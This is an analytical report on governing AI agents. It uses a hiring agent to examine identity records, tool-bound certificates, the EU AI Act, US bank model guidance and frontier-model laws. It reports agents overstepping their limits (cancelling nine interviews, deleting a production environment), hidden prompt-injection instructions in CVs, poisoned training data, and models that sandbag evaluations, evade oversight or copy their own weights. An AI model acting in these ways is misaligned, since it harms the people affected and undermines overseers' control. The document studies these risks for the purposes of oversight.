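An account is good for assigning responsibility because it can stay the same for years, but it is less useful for an investigation. If three copies of the hiring agent run at once and one reads a CV with a hidden instruction, the employer needs to know which copy it was. SPIFFE identities can help with that.

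A fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal a change of model, but the employer can't take one of a commercial model that it reaches only over the internet, so it would have to rely on the developer. The fingerprint also wouldn't distinguish the employer's agent from other companies' agents, many of which may run on the same weights. A useful record would probably combine an account, an instance and a configuration version with the model name and version that the developer reports.

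### Binding a certificate to an agent's tools

Suppose the vendor adds a web browser to the hiring agent. The agent's login and tokens still work, but it can now look up candidates on social media, which nobody at the employer agreed to. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change.

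A digital certificate is a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to its holder. Websites use them to prove that they are genuine. Zhou adds a fingerprint of the agent's tools:

$$H^{cert} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(\{(sid_i, ver_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^n))$$

For each of the agent's $n$ tools, the list contains the tool's name ($sid_i$), version ($ver_i$), fingerprint ($h_i$) and permissions ($P_i$). "Canonical" means the software always writes the list in the same format. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short code, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code.

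When the agent asks to use a protected resource, a verifier recalculates the code from the agent's current tools. The codes must match, so adding the browser would block the agent's access until an authorised person or organisation approved the new tool set. The verifier also checks the chain of signatures behind the certificate, whether the resource is too sensitive for this agent, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. The basic version of the whole check takes about 97 millionths of a second. In tests with real model calls and chains of five to twenty agents, the system detected seven attack scenarios as they happened and raised no false alarms, though Zhou also chose the scenarios.

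Zhou takes the fingerprint of a tool's source code if the code is public. Otherwise, the fingerprint covers only the tool's public description, including its name, version and request format, so a supplier that changed what the tool does without changing that description would pass the check. The comparison also assumes that the agent, or an attacker who controls it, cannot falsify the list of current tools. An agent whose tools change daily would need a new approval every day, which would soon tempt people to approve changes without reading them.

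Zhou leaves memory and conversation out of the fingerprint because every new message would otherwise invalidate the certificate. The hiring agent could therefore accumulate six months of misleading notes about candidates and still present a valid certificate.

The certificate also names the model's provider, identity and version, but a name does not prove which model actually ran. One remedy is special hardware that vouches for the software running on it. Another is to replay a sample of past requests on the declared model and compare the outputs. If $n$ replays all match, Zhou puts an upper limit on the share of requests, $\epsilon$, on which a substituted model could be behaving differently:

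$$\epsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

A model that differs on a share $\epsilon$ of requests passes $n$ random checks with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The auditor chooses a threshold $\alpha$ and rules out any $\epsilon$ for which this probability is below $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the model could still differ on up to 26% of requests after ten clean replays. After a hundred, the limit falls to about 3%, which is 90 applications a year for an employer that receives 3,000.

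Replaying works better with some models than others, because some more consistently produce the same output from the same input. Zhou found that this consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers. If one agent can't be replayed, every agent that relies on its output can't be verified either. More fundamentally, a replay tests only whether the declared model produced a ranking. If that model marks down career gaps, it will do so again in the replay, and the check will pass.

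### What a record must contain

Imagine that a candidate asks in June why the agent ranked her low in January. To reconstruct the decision, the employer would need:

- the agent's identity, and the versions of its model, prompt and tools at the time;
- the person or organisation it acted for, and the authority it had received;
- everything the model was given, including her application, the job criteria, notes from memory and any documents it looked up, with the source of each;
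- every tool call, with its details and result;
- any approval, including who gave it and what they saw.

The source of each piece of text in a log is easy to overlook. If another applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to favour him, a log that merged all the text into one prompt would make the instruction appear to come from the employer. This is a good reason for the concept paper to treat tracking prompts and data as a separate area.

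The employer also needs to know which rules applied in January. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a signed receipt for each action that records the delegation and the exact version of every policy behind the decision to allow it. An auditor can run the action through those policies again and check that the decision is the same. This replay is more reliable than Zhou's because fixed rules always produce the same result. However, it reconstructs only the decision to allow the action and doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

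Someone who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. Zhou's design makes this detectable by giving each record a signature and a fingerprint of the previous record, so an edited record no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. The chain cannot reveal an action that no software recorded. To protect privacy, the design stores only fingerprints of the content. These can prove that a CV on file is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover the CV from them, so the employer would have to keep the original somewhere else, for as long as data protection law permits.

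A reasoning trace belongs in the file too, but it is weaker evidence than the other records. The calendar server records a booking and the approval software records a recruiter's click without relying on the model's account of itself. The trace is the model's own account of its reasoning, and it may leave out what determined the ranking.

Inputs also allow an investigator to test an explanation. If the trace attributes the low rank to a missing forklift licence, the employer can check the application for one, then run the application again without the career gap to see whether the rank changes. Several runs would be sensible, since the model's output may vary even when the input stays the same. Neither test is possible with the trace alone. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, but logging intent is a different problem from logging actions,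 because an agent's statement of its intent may be wrong from the start, even if tamper-proofing shows that nobody has altered it since.

When people approve requests without properly reviewing them, their approvals offer less protection and are weaker evidence. NIST compares frequent requests from agents to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until someone accepts one. A recruiter who has clicked "allow" three hundred times in a week may have read none of the requests.

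### When an authorised agent does the wrong thing

A manager asks the hiring agent to clear her Thursday. She means her internal meetings, but the agent cancels nine final interviews and emails the candidates. The agent's identity is genuine, its token covers the calendar and email, and the log is complete. Every part of the identity system has worked, but it hasn't prevented the mistake.

Kaul and colleagues regard this as the main gap in identity and authorisation. They define the failure as a proposed action $\alpha$ that meets two conditions:

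$$\mathcal{R}_S(\alpha) = \text{Valid} \quad \land \quad \alpha \notin \mathcal{I}_O$$

$\mathcal{R}_S$ is the access check by the system that receives the request, and $\mathcal{I}_O$ is the set of actions that the agent's owner wants. The paper's example is an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. The access check can confirm that a refund is within the limit, but it can't determine whether the refund needed a manager's approval or the customer's consent.

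One reply is that identity is useful even though it doesn't guarantee good decisions. When an employee cancels the wrong meetings, their login lets the company find out what happened, put it right and decide who was responsible. In the Thursday case, the log would show the manager's words, the agent's nine cancellations and the absence of any confirmation step. The employer could apologise to the nine people affected that afternoon and then ask the vendor for a confirmation step. Without the log, the employer might not learn of the mistake until a candidate complained.

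This is a reasonable defence when the damage can be repaired. It is much weaker when an agent transfers money abroad or deletes the only copy of a file. An agent can also make far more mistakes in an hour than an employee can.

Kaul and colleagues therefore add a check between authorisation and action. It applies the strictest result from three sources: the authority the agent has received, a set of rules signed by its owner, and the receiving system's description of what the action does and whether it can be reversed. If the manager's rules required a review before the agent cancelled several outside meetings, the agent could not cancel them until she approved, even though the token allowed it. Her approval could satisfy the review, but it could not authorise anything the token did not cover. For agents that run for months, the design refreshes the policies continuously and lets the owner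 revoke the delegation.

The manager's signed rules, like other rules for agents, cover only what she thought of. Kaul and colleagues also say that their framework does not defend against prompt injection or correct a badly aligned model. The framework could still block an action caused by either if the action breaks a rule.

Incident response may also need to change, since many security procedures assume an attacker. Slides from a NIST workshop on AI incidents propose two workstreams, one for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction. No attacker caused the nine cancelled interviews, so they would belong in the second.

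Neither remedy works as well if the agent gives applicants lower scores for career gaps. Sending every score to a recruiter would remove most of the reason for having the agent, and logs can link the pattern to a change in the agent only if the agent changed. If it had ranked applicants this way from the first day, the employer would have to ask whether it had ever been fit to rank people.

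## The case for approving a system for a stated purpose

An agent can be fit for one purpose and unfit for another. The language model inside the hiring agent may also plan holidays and summarise contracts for other companies' customers. If training left the model with a slight bias against people with career gaps, this won't matter to someone planning a holiday, but it may prevent an applicant from getting a job. Someone who examined only the model would have to guess which uses to worry about.

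Product safety law makes manufacturers say what a product is for and show, before they sell it, that it is safe for that use. The AI Act applies the same method to AI systems. The hiring vendor would assess the model, prompt, memory and tools together, because a fault can come from the combination. For example, a model that scores work histories fairly might start penalising parents when prompted to value "uninterrupted experience". The assessment also takes place before the agent rejects anyone, whereas a log helps only afterwards. The company that built the agent has to do this work, since candidates have no way to test it.

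American bank regulators, who have supervised statistical models for much longer, also link a model's risk to how it is used. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that similar models may pose different risks at different banks, and that even a sound and accurate model is risky if a bank misapplies it.

### How the AI Act covers agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act covers agents, though not as a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and its interface usually makes the whole an AI system, so the rules for models and systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

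Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches this definition to agents clause by clause. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before every step and one that never asks. Adaptiveness covers an agent's memory, and influence on an environment covers its use of tools, such as the hiring agent's email account.

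*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. A system can enter that category in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as some medical devices do. Or its provider may intend it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, both of which the hiring agent does.

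### Working out the intended purpose

The high-risk test depends on the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how the Commission reads this test. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

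The Commission says it includes recruitment because hiring decisions are the main way into the labour market and employers hold far more power and information than applicants. One of its examples of a high-risk system runs background checks and flags problems such as unexplained employment gaps. A person formally reviews the results, but in practice the system's output heavily influences who advances.

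A product like X0PA's would still be classified as high-risk if a company sold it in the EU, even though recruiters make the final decisions. The Commission reasons that human review doesn't change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight doesn't exempt them.

Systems that fall under Annex III are exempt if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. An agent that only converted CVs into a standard format could qualify, and so could one that wrote job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications. If the second agent decided itself which qualifications the job needed, it would be high-risk. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The hiring agent scores people on their work histories, so that rule alone would almost certainly disqualify it.

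A vendor might try to avoid the rules by splitting the hiring agent into three agents, one to read CVs, one to score them and one to book interviews. The Commission would assess all three as one system if their linked actions together served a high-risk purpose, so an assessment can cover more than a single model or program. It would not cover a calendar tool that the vendor sold separately and that had no influence on who got an interview.

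Agents with no particular job are harder to classify. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that can "handle any task". The European Commission would count high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose unless the company consistently ruled them out in its terms, instructions and marketing. Banning its use for recruitment in the terms of service would not help if the company's website showed the assistant sorting CVs.

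Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification because it had been unclear whether a provider could escape the high-risk rules just by describing its product differently. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls it a very significant expansion of scope that could bring in chatbots and agentic systems. Both reactions are reasonable. The draft closes a loophole, but it also gives every seller of a general agent a reason to add the same exclusions to all its documents, whether or not it expects customers to follow them.

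### A later start

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start applying to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, including the hiring agent;
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products.

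The legislators explain that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Under a grace period, a vendor that lawfully put its hiring agent on the market before a cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

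The Act already prohibits certain harmful forms of manipulation, and since August 2026 providers have had transparency duties if their agents interact with people. A candidate should therefore learn that she is writing to an AI system, but the vendor does not yet have to show that the system is fit to judge her.

### What the duties require of the hiring agent

The high-risk duties cover more of the agent than permissions or identities do, but they reach its parts unevenly.

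| Duty | What the hiring vendor must do | Layer it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Look for foreseeable harms, such as unfair treatment of career gaps, and reduce them | Potentially all three |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the agent's design and testing, and how it uses the licensed model | Configuration in detail; internals on paper |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the agent so that it records events automatically | External control |
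| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let recruiters understand, override and stop the agent | Mostly external control |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Declare how accurate the agent is, and make it resilient to errors and attacks | Behaviour of the whole agent; internals indirectly |

The documentation duty is the most direct way to learn about the internals, since the vendor has to describe any pre-trained model it obtained from someone else and how it integrated that model. But a vendor that rents the model can pass on only what the developer has told it, which may include nothing about career gaps. Authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets, and to its source code under certain conditions.

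The logging requirement makes some good record-keeping practices a legal duty. If the agent scored 3,000 applicants, its provider would have to log events, however burdensome that was.

Accuracy is harder to define. Article 15 makes the vendor state the agent's level of accuracy, which requires someone to be able to tell a correct output from an incorrect one. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention, where no single answer is right. Ranking job candidates raises the same problem, since two good recruiters may disagree about who is best. The vendor could still measure narrower things, such as how often the agent misreads a certificate, or whether two applications that differ only in a career gap receive the same score. Those figures would be useful,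 but a vendor could meet the requirement with an accuracy figure that had little to do with fairness.

The robustness requirement fits agents better. Article 15 calls for high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act implements this mainly through technical redundancy, such as backups, and does not address an agent whose objectives gradually shift. A backup copy of the hiring agent would keep the service running during a failure, but it would rank applicants the same way as the original.

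They raise a similar concern about security, because the Act does not include prompt injection in its list of attacks. A hidden instruction in a CV might still fall under the general duty of cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues say that providers must find a way to limit an agent's privileges outside the model. One way would be to have software control whether the agent can delete records, which would bring the structural controls that IMDA recommends into a legal assessment.

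The human oversight duty relies on a person being able to halt a system with a "stop button" or something similar. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that this is much too simple for agents that act faster than people can follow and whose actions may be impossible to undo. If the hiring agent has already sent 400 rejections when a recruiter presses the button, stopping it prevents further rejections but won't undo those already sent. The duty would be more effective if the vendor built in a delay before sending, or an alert for unusual numbers of rejections. Article 14 allows such designs, but Gardhouse and Oueslati would like the technical standards to address them explicitly.

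The hiring vendor would also check its own agent and declare that it complies, rather than get approval from an outside body. Among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones may currently involve an outside assessment body. National authorities can investigate afterwards but may have limited resources. Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They add that the Act doesn't let citizens sue under it, so a rejected candidate would have to complain to an authority or rely on other law.

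### How banks validate a model

US bank regulators have traditionally expected banks to examine a model's design even when someone else built it. For example, a large bank that buys a model to estimate loan losses should try to find out why the model works. The AI Act does not require the employer that deploys the hiring agent to examine the agent's design.

The regulators call this assessing the model's conceptual soundness. Take a model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. The people validating it examine and document:

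- the design, including the main modelling choices and the data the developers selected;
- the assumptions and judgments behind it, such as a belief that past borrowers resemble future ones;
- how the developers built and tested it.

Reviewers might ask why the developers used only five years of loans, and whether those years included a recession. The theory matters most for some models, while the Federal Reserve considers interpretability measures or comparisons with other models more practical for others. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares predicted defaults with actual ones. The bank keeps monitoring the model in case its performance deteriorates. The reviewers should have the expertise to criticise the model, the independence to do so honestly, and enough standing to get it changed.

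A bank can therefore reject a model that has performed well if its results depend on an assumption that may soon fail. For instance, a model's accuracy during a boom is weak evidence that it will be accurate in a recession. A bank that judged the model by outcomes alone would not discover the problem until losses had begun.

On 17 April 2026, however, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A footnote explains that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in the same words, and neither document gives more detail.

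Another likely reason is that soundness is difficult to assess when there is no explicit theory to check. An OCC report, as summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2026), lists a lack of explainability and still-evolving validation methods among the problems of more advanced AI. A bank could ask about the five years of data behind its loan-default model, but it usually cannot find out exactly what data a commercial language model was trained on, and nobody deliberately chose most of that model's internal features.

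Difficulty alone does not fully justify excluding agents, since the guidance already allows for models that are hard to explain. It accepts benchmarking, and it tells banks to apply its principles to vendors' products even when the vendor withholds the code, data or method. The agencies could have asked for a weaker form of validation for agents. But a bank that certified a model as sound without being able to examine it might trust the model too much, and excluding agents at least avoids creating an impression of soundness.

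The agencies expect banks to choose appropriate controls for agents under their own risk management practices, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even for the models it covers, it sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies have announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but in June The Financial Express still described it as planned. An opinion piece in American Banker complains that bankers must answer many of the questions about agents on their own.

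The two approaches thus leave opposite gaps. An agent that assessed individuals' creditworthiness would be high-risk under the EU rules, but those rules would not require the bank using it to validate the model's design. The American guidance recommends such validation for an ordinary credit model but does not cover the agent.

### Risks that arise after the assessment

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's method does not suit agents because it is "artifact-centric", meaning it regulates models and systems as separate technical objects whose risks can be identified in advance. But an agent's risks depend on where it operates, which tools it can use and what permissions it has, and these may change after the assessment.

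They illustrate the problem with experiments in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first, Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then ran at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

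The system and its intended purpose were the same at both sites. An honest assessment at Anthropic's offices would still have given the *Journal* false confidence. The hiring agent could fail in a similar way if the vendor tested it on warehouse job applications and an employer then used it to recruit nurses, who more often take career breaks to care for children. Both uses are recruitment, so the legal category would not change. A good assessment would test several occupations, but it couldn't cover every employer's criteria, data and habits.

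The classification can also miss dangerous agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Nannini and colleagues list coding agents under transparency and product security rules, but not under the high-risk rules. An agent with the power to disable a company's systems may therefore face lighter duties under the Act than one that scores CVs. That is defensible if the law mainly aims to protect people's rights, but it is a weakness in a law also meant to protect safety.

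Gardhouse and colleagues want governance to cover the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, in addition to assessing the system itself. They want it to use the law that already regulates those surroundings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

### When responsibility is spread across many companies

Their second criticism is what they call the many-hands problem. The developer, the vendor and the employer each see only part of the agent, and the Act relies on each company to disclose what the next one needs to know. Even a well-informed employer may be unable to monitor or override the agent without the vendor's help. Each company could meet its own duties and a risk could still go unnoticed because nobody had enough information to see it.

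If the hiring agent uses another company's service to verify diplomas, that tool supplier is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act, so the vendor has to obtain what it needs through a contract. A large vendor may manage this, but a small one has little influence over a supplier with thousands of customers.

Supervision is also split. The EU's AI Office supervises an agent only in certain cases, mainly when the same corporate group developed both the agent and its general-purpose model. Since the hiring vendor licenses its model from someone else, a national authority would normally supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model. If the two disagreed about where the bias against career gaps came from, each might wait for the other to act.

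The recent changes to the Act help with part of this. If the employer buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank applicants, it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider and takes on the duties in the table. The original supplier must then share technical documentation and known limitations, and give targeted access for testing. However, the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt the assistant for high-risk uses. The employer would then have all the provider's duties while knowing very little about the assistant. This may be fair, since the employer ignored a warning, and it should discourage others. But it doesn't help applicants if the employer never realises that it has become a provider.

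### The laws that already apply

In response to this criticism, Nannini and colleagues argue that scholars have described the strain on the Act without working out what it already requires of companies. They think lawmakers deliberately left "agent" undefined so that the rules would survive changes in technology. On their reading, an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, rather than on its architecture, which most agents share.

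A provider should therefore begin by listing all the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. The hiring agent ranks candidates, so its provider would need to consult the AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. Depending on what the agent does and how the vendor supplies it, other laws may apply, including the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, and the revised Product Liability Directive. If the vendor let the agent publish job advertisements on a social network, the vendor would also have to check the rules for online platforms.

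This is a good answer to the claim that the law treats agents as isolated objects. The vendor cannot complete the inventory without studying the agent's tools and surroundings, including the diploma service. The AI Act's risk management duty should lead the vendor to consider what might go wrong there. The GDPR already applies, so applicants have some protection despite the delay to the high-risk rules.

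Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. If six months of notes changed the hiring agent's rankings and the vendor could not reconstruct how, the agent would be unlawful once the rules applied. Gardhouse and colleagues think the law does not fit such agents. Nannini and colleagues' view that the agents do not yet comply gives vendors a much stronger incentive to limit memory or make its effects traceable.

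Nannini and colleagues' argument is less convincing as a description of what will happen in practice. The vendor will be assessing itself, so a duty to trace an agent's behaviour protects applicants only if the vendor does so honestly or an authority checks. The technical standards that should turn general duties into specific tests were unfinished when the paper appeared in April 2026 and were due to be completed at the end of the year. Nannini and colleagues themselves note that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. An inventory would also record the vendor's reliance on the diploma service but give the vendor no power over that service.

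The vendor's power over the model is also limited. If it found in testing that the model was biased against applicants with career gaps, it could rewrite the prompt, correct the scores or switch to another model, but it could not retrain the one it licensed. Every other vendor using the same model for recruitment would have to find and work around the bias separately. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are better dealt with once, in the model, than repeatedly in each product that uses it.

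## The case for regulating the underlying model and its developer

Suppose forty vendors build hiring agents on the same language model, and the model marks down applicants with career gaps. The developer could correct the model once, and the correction would reach every agent that moved to the new version. Most of the real agents that Staufer and colleagues studied likewise depend on a few companies' models.

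Training also produces much of what can make an agent dangerous. An agent needs a tool to run code on a company's network, but its skill at finding security flaws there comes from the model's weights. Its propensities, such as a tendency to deceive people, also come from the weights. A careful vendor can withhold the tool, but the model keeps the skill, and a less careful vendor may give the same model that tool.

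The developer is best placed to look for these problems because it has the training data and can test versions of the model not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. The hiring vendor sees only the finished product, in which refusals may hide a dangerous ability until someone finds a prompt that gets around them.

Some harms don't involve a customer. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the access limits, logs or approval steps that a customer would set up. A developer may also use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, and customers can't reduce the risk during that time.

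### Four sets of rules and their current status

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how a developer can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance, but the duties it covers are binding. The European Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

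The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original's obligations were broad but not specific enough, and the amendments align it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the new text.

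The FRONTIER Act would create a national version. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.

| Rules | Main threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
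| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Published in July 2025; the Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties began on 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 | Amendments signed on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
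| FRONTIER Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations; further duties depend on revenue and AI spending | A bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 |

Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets, so the RAISE Act could lose much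 of its force soon after taking effect.

### What the EU Code requires of a model

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to identify the model's systemic risks, test for them, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

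Many of the capabilities that the Code tells developers to consider matter mostly for agents. They include working autonomously, planning far ahead, using tools, recognising an evaluation and evading human oversight. Developers must also consider the model's propensities, including misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning acting without reasonable regard for legal duties. They must consider the model's surroundings too, such as the tools it can reach and how closely people supervise it.

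The tests have to be at least state of the art, and testers must try to bring out everything the model can do. They should match the skill of likely attackers and give the model software and tools like those it will have once deployed. A developer that expects vendors to build coding agents should therefore let the model edit and run code in tests, rather than only ask it questions about programming. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. As Apollo Research (2026) points out, the required evaluations cover loss of control as well as misuse. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

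If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, reduce the risk and repeat the assessment. This limits what the developer can release, but the developer sets most of the criteria itself. It chooses the risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and may also include propensities. A new model that was no more capable than the last but lied more often could stay in the same tier. The developer would still have to justify the model's overall risk to the EU's AI Office, which would make the increase in lying hard to ignore if the tests had detected it.

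The justification goes into a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model is on the market. The report describes the training method and data, the principles the model is supposed to follow, and its system prompt. It also contains the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The samples can help officials spot a badly designed test, which a summary score can hide. They might notice, for example, that a model scored well on honesty because the questions gave it no reason to lie.

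This method may not cover the career-gap bias. Discriminatory bias is on the list of propensities, and forty hiring agents could spread it across the labour market. However, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also mark down people with career gaps. A developer could reasonably conclude that the problem falls outside the chapter, which would leave it to the high-risk rules for the hiring agent.

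Parts of the Code also cover the model's internals and training. Evaluators must receive adequate access to the model, including its activations and gradients "as appropriate". (Gradients measure how much a small change in a weight or input would change the result.) The Code also gives examples of changes a developer might make to training. One is to filter out data that could teach a model to write reasoning traces that do not reflect how it reaches its answers. Another is to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it refuses certain requests. Both would change the weights, but a developer can choose other measures if they reduce the risk enough.

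### Protecting the weights

The Code is much more specific about keeping the weights safe. A signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use in temporary memory;
- limit access to authorised people and software, and check those authorisations at least every six months;
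- carry out background checks on staff who could read or change the weights;
- run models inside isolated environments so that they cannot copy their own weights elsewhere.

The last measure treats both the model itself and dishonest employees as possible insider threats. A developer may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. The developer is exempt from all of them if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

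This kind of security supports every other control on the list. A developer that has spent months training its model to refuse requests for help with weapons would lose most of the benefit if someone stole the weights and trained the refusals away. But security does not change what the model has learned. Even if a developer protected a biased model perfectly, all forty hiring agents would still have its bias.

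One security measure does cover how the model was trained. It requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, because a saboteur could plant examples that make the model misbehave later. This check might find records that an intruder added to the developer's files, but it is not meant to find a prejudice against career gaps that the model learned from millions of genuine web pages.

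### What the American laws require

SB 53 works mostly by requiring developers to publish information. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, how it reduces the risk, which outside parties assess that risk, and how it secures unreleased weights. The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results.

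The law requires the developer to follow the framework it has published and bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but it does not set the thresholds or choose the tests. If a company promises to test each model for skill at cyberattacks, skipping the test would break the law. The weakness is that a company can promise less. A cautious lawyer may advise publishing only commitments that the company is certain to meet, which could make the framework vaguer than it would have been without the law.

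The law also covers only extreme harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Forty biased hiring agents could harm thousands of applicants and still fall far outside this definition.

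New York's law is almost the same as California's, but it requires a framework "in detail" and creates an office within the state's financial regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine says the regulator has broad powers to make and enforce rules. If it uses them to specify what "in detail" means, New York's law could become stricter than California's without another vote.

The FRONTIER Act would go further than both. A new federal official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with an empty one. Each large developer would need an annual independent audit of whether it follows its framework. Very large developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether the framework itself is good enough.

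The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusual standard for those verifiers. Risk reduction is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The verifier therefore has to assess the model rather than paperwork, which is extremely hard. For example, a model might speed up drug research and also slightly raise the chance of an engineered pandemic. Two competent verifiers could assign very different probabilities to the pandemic and reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

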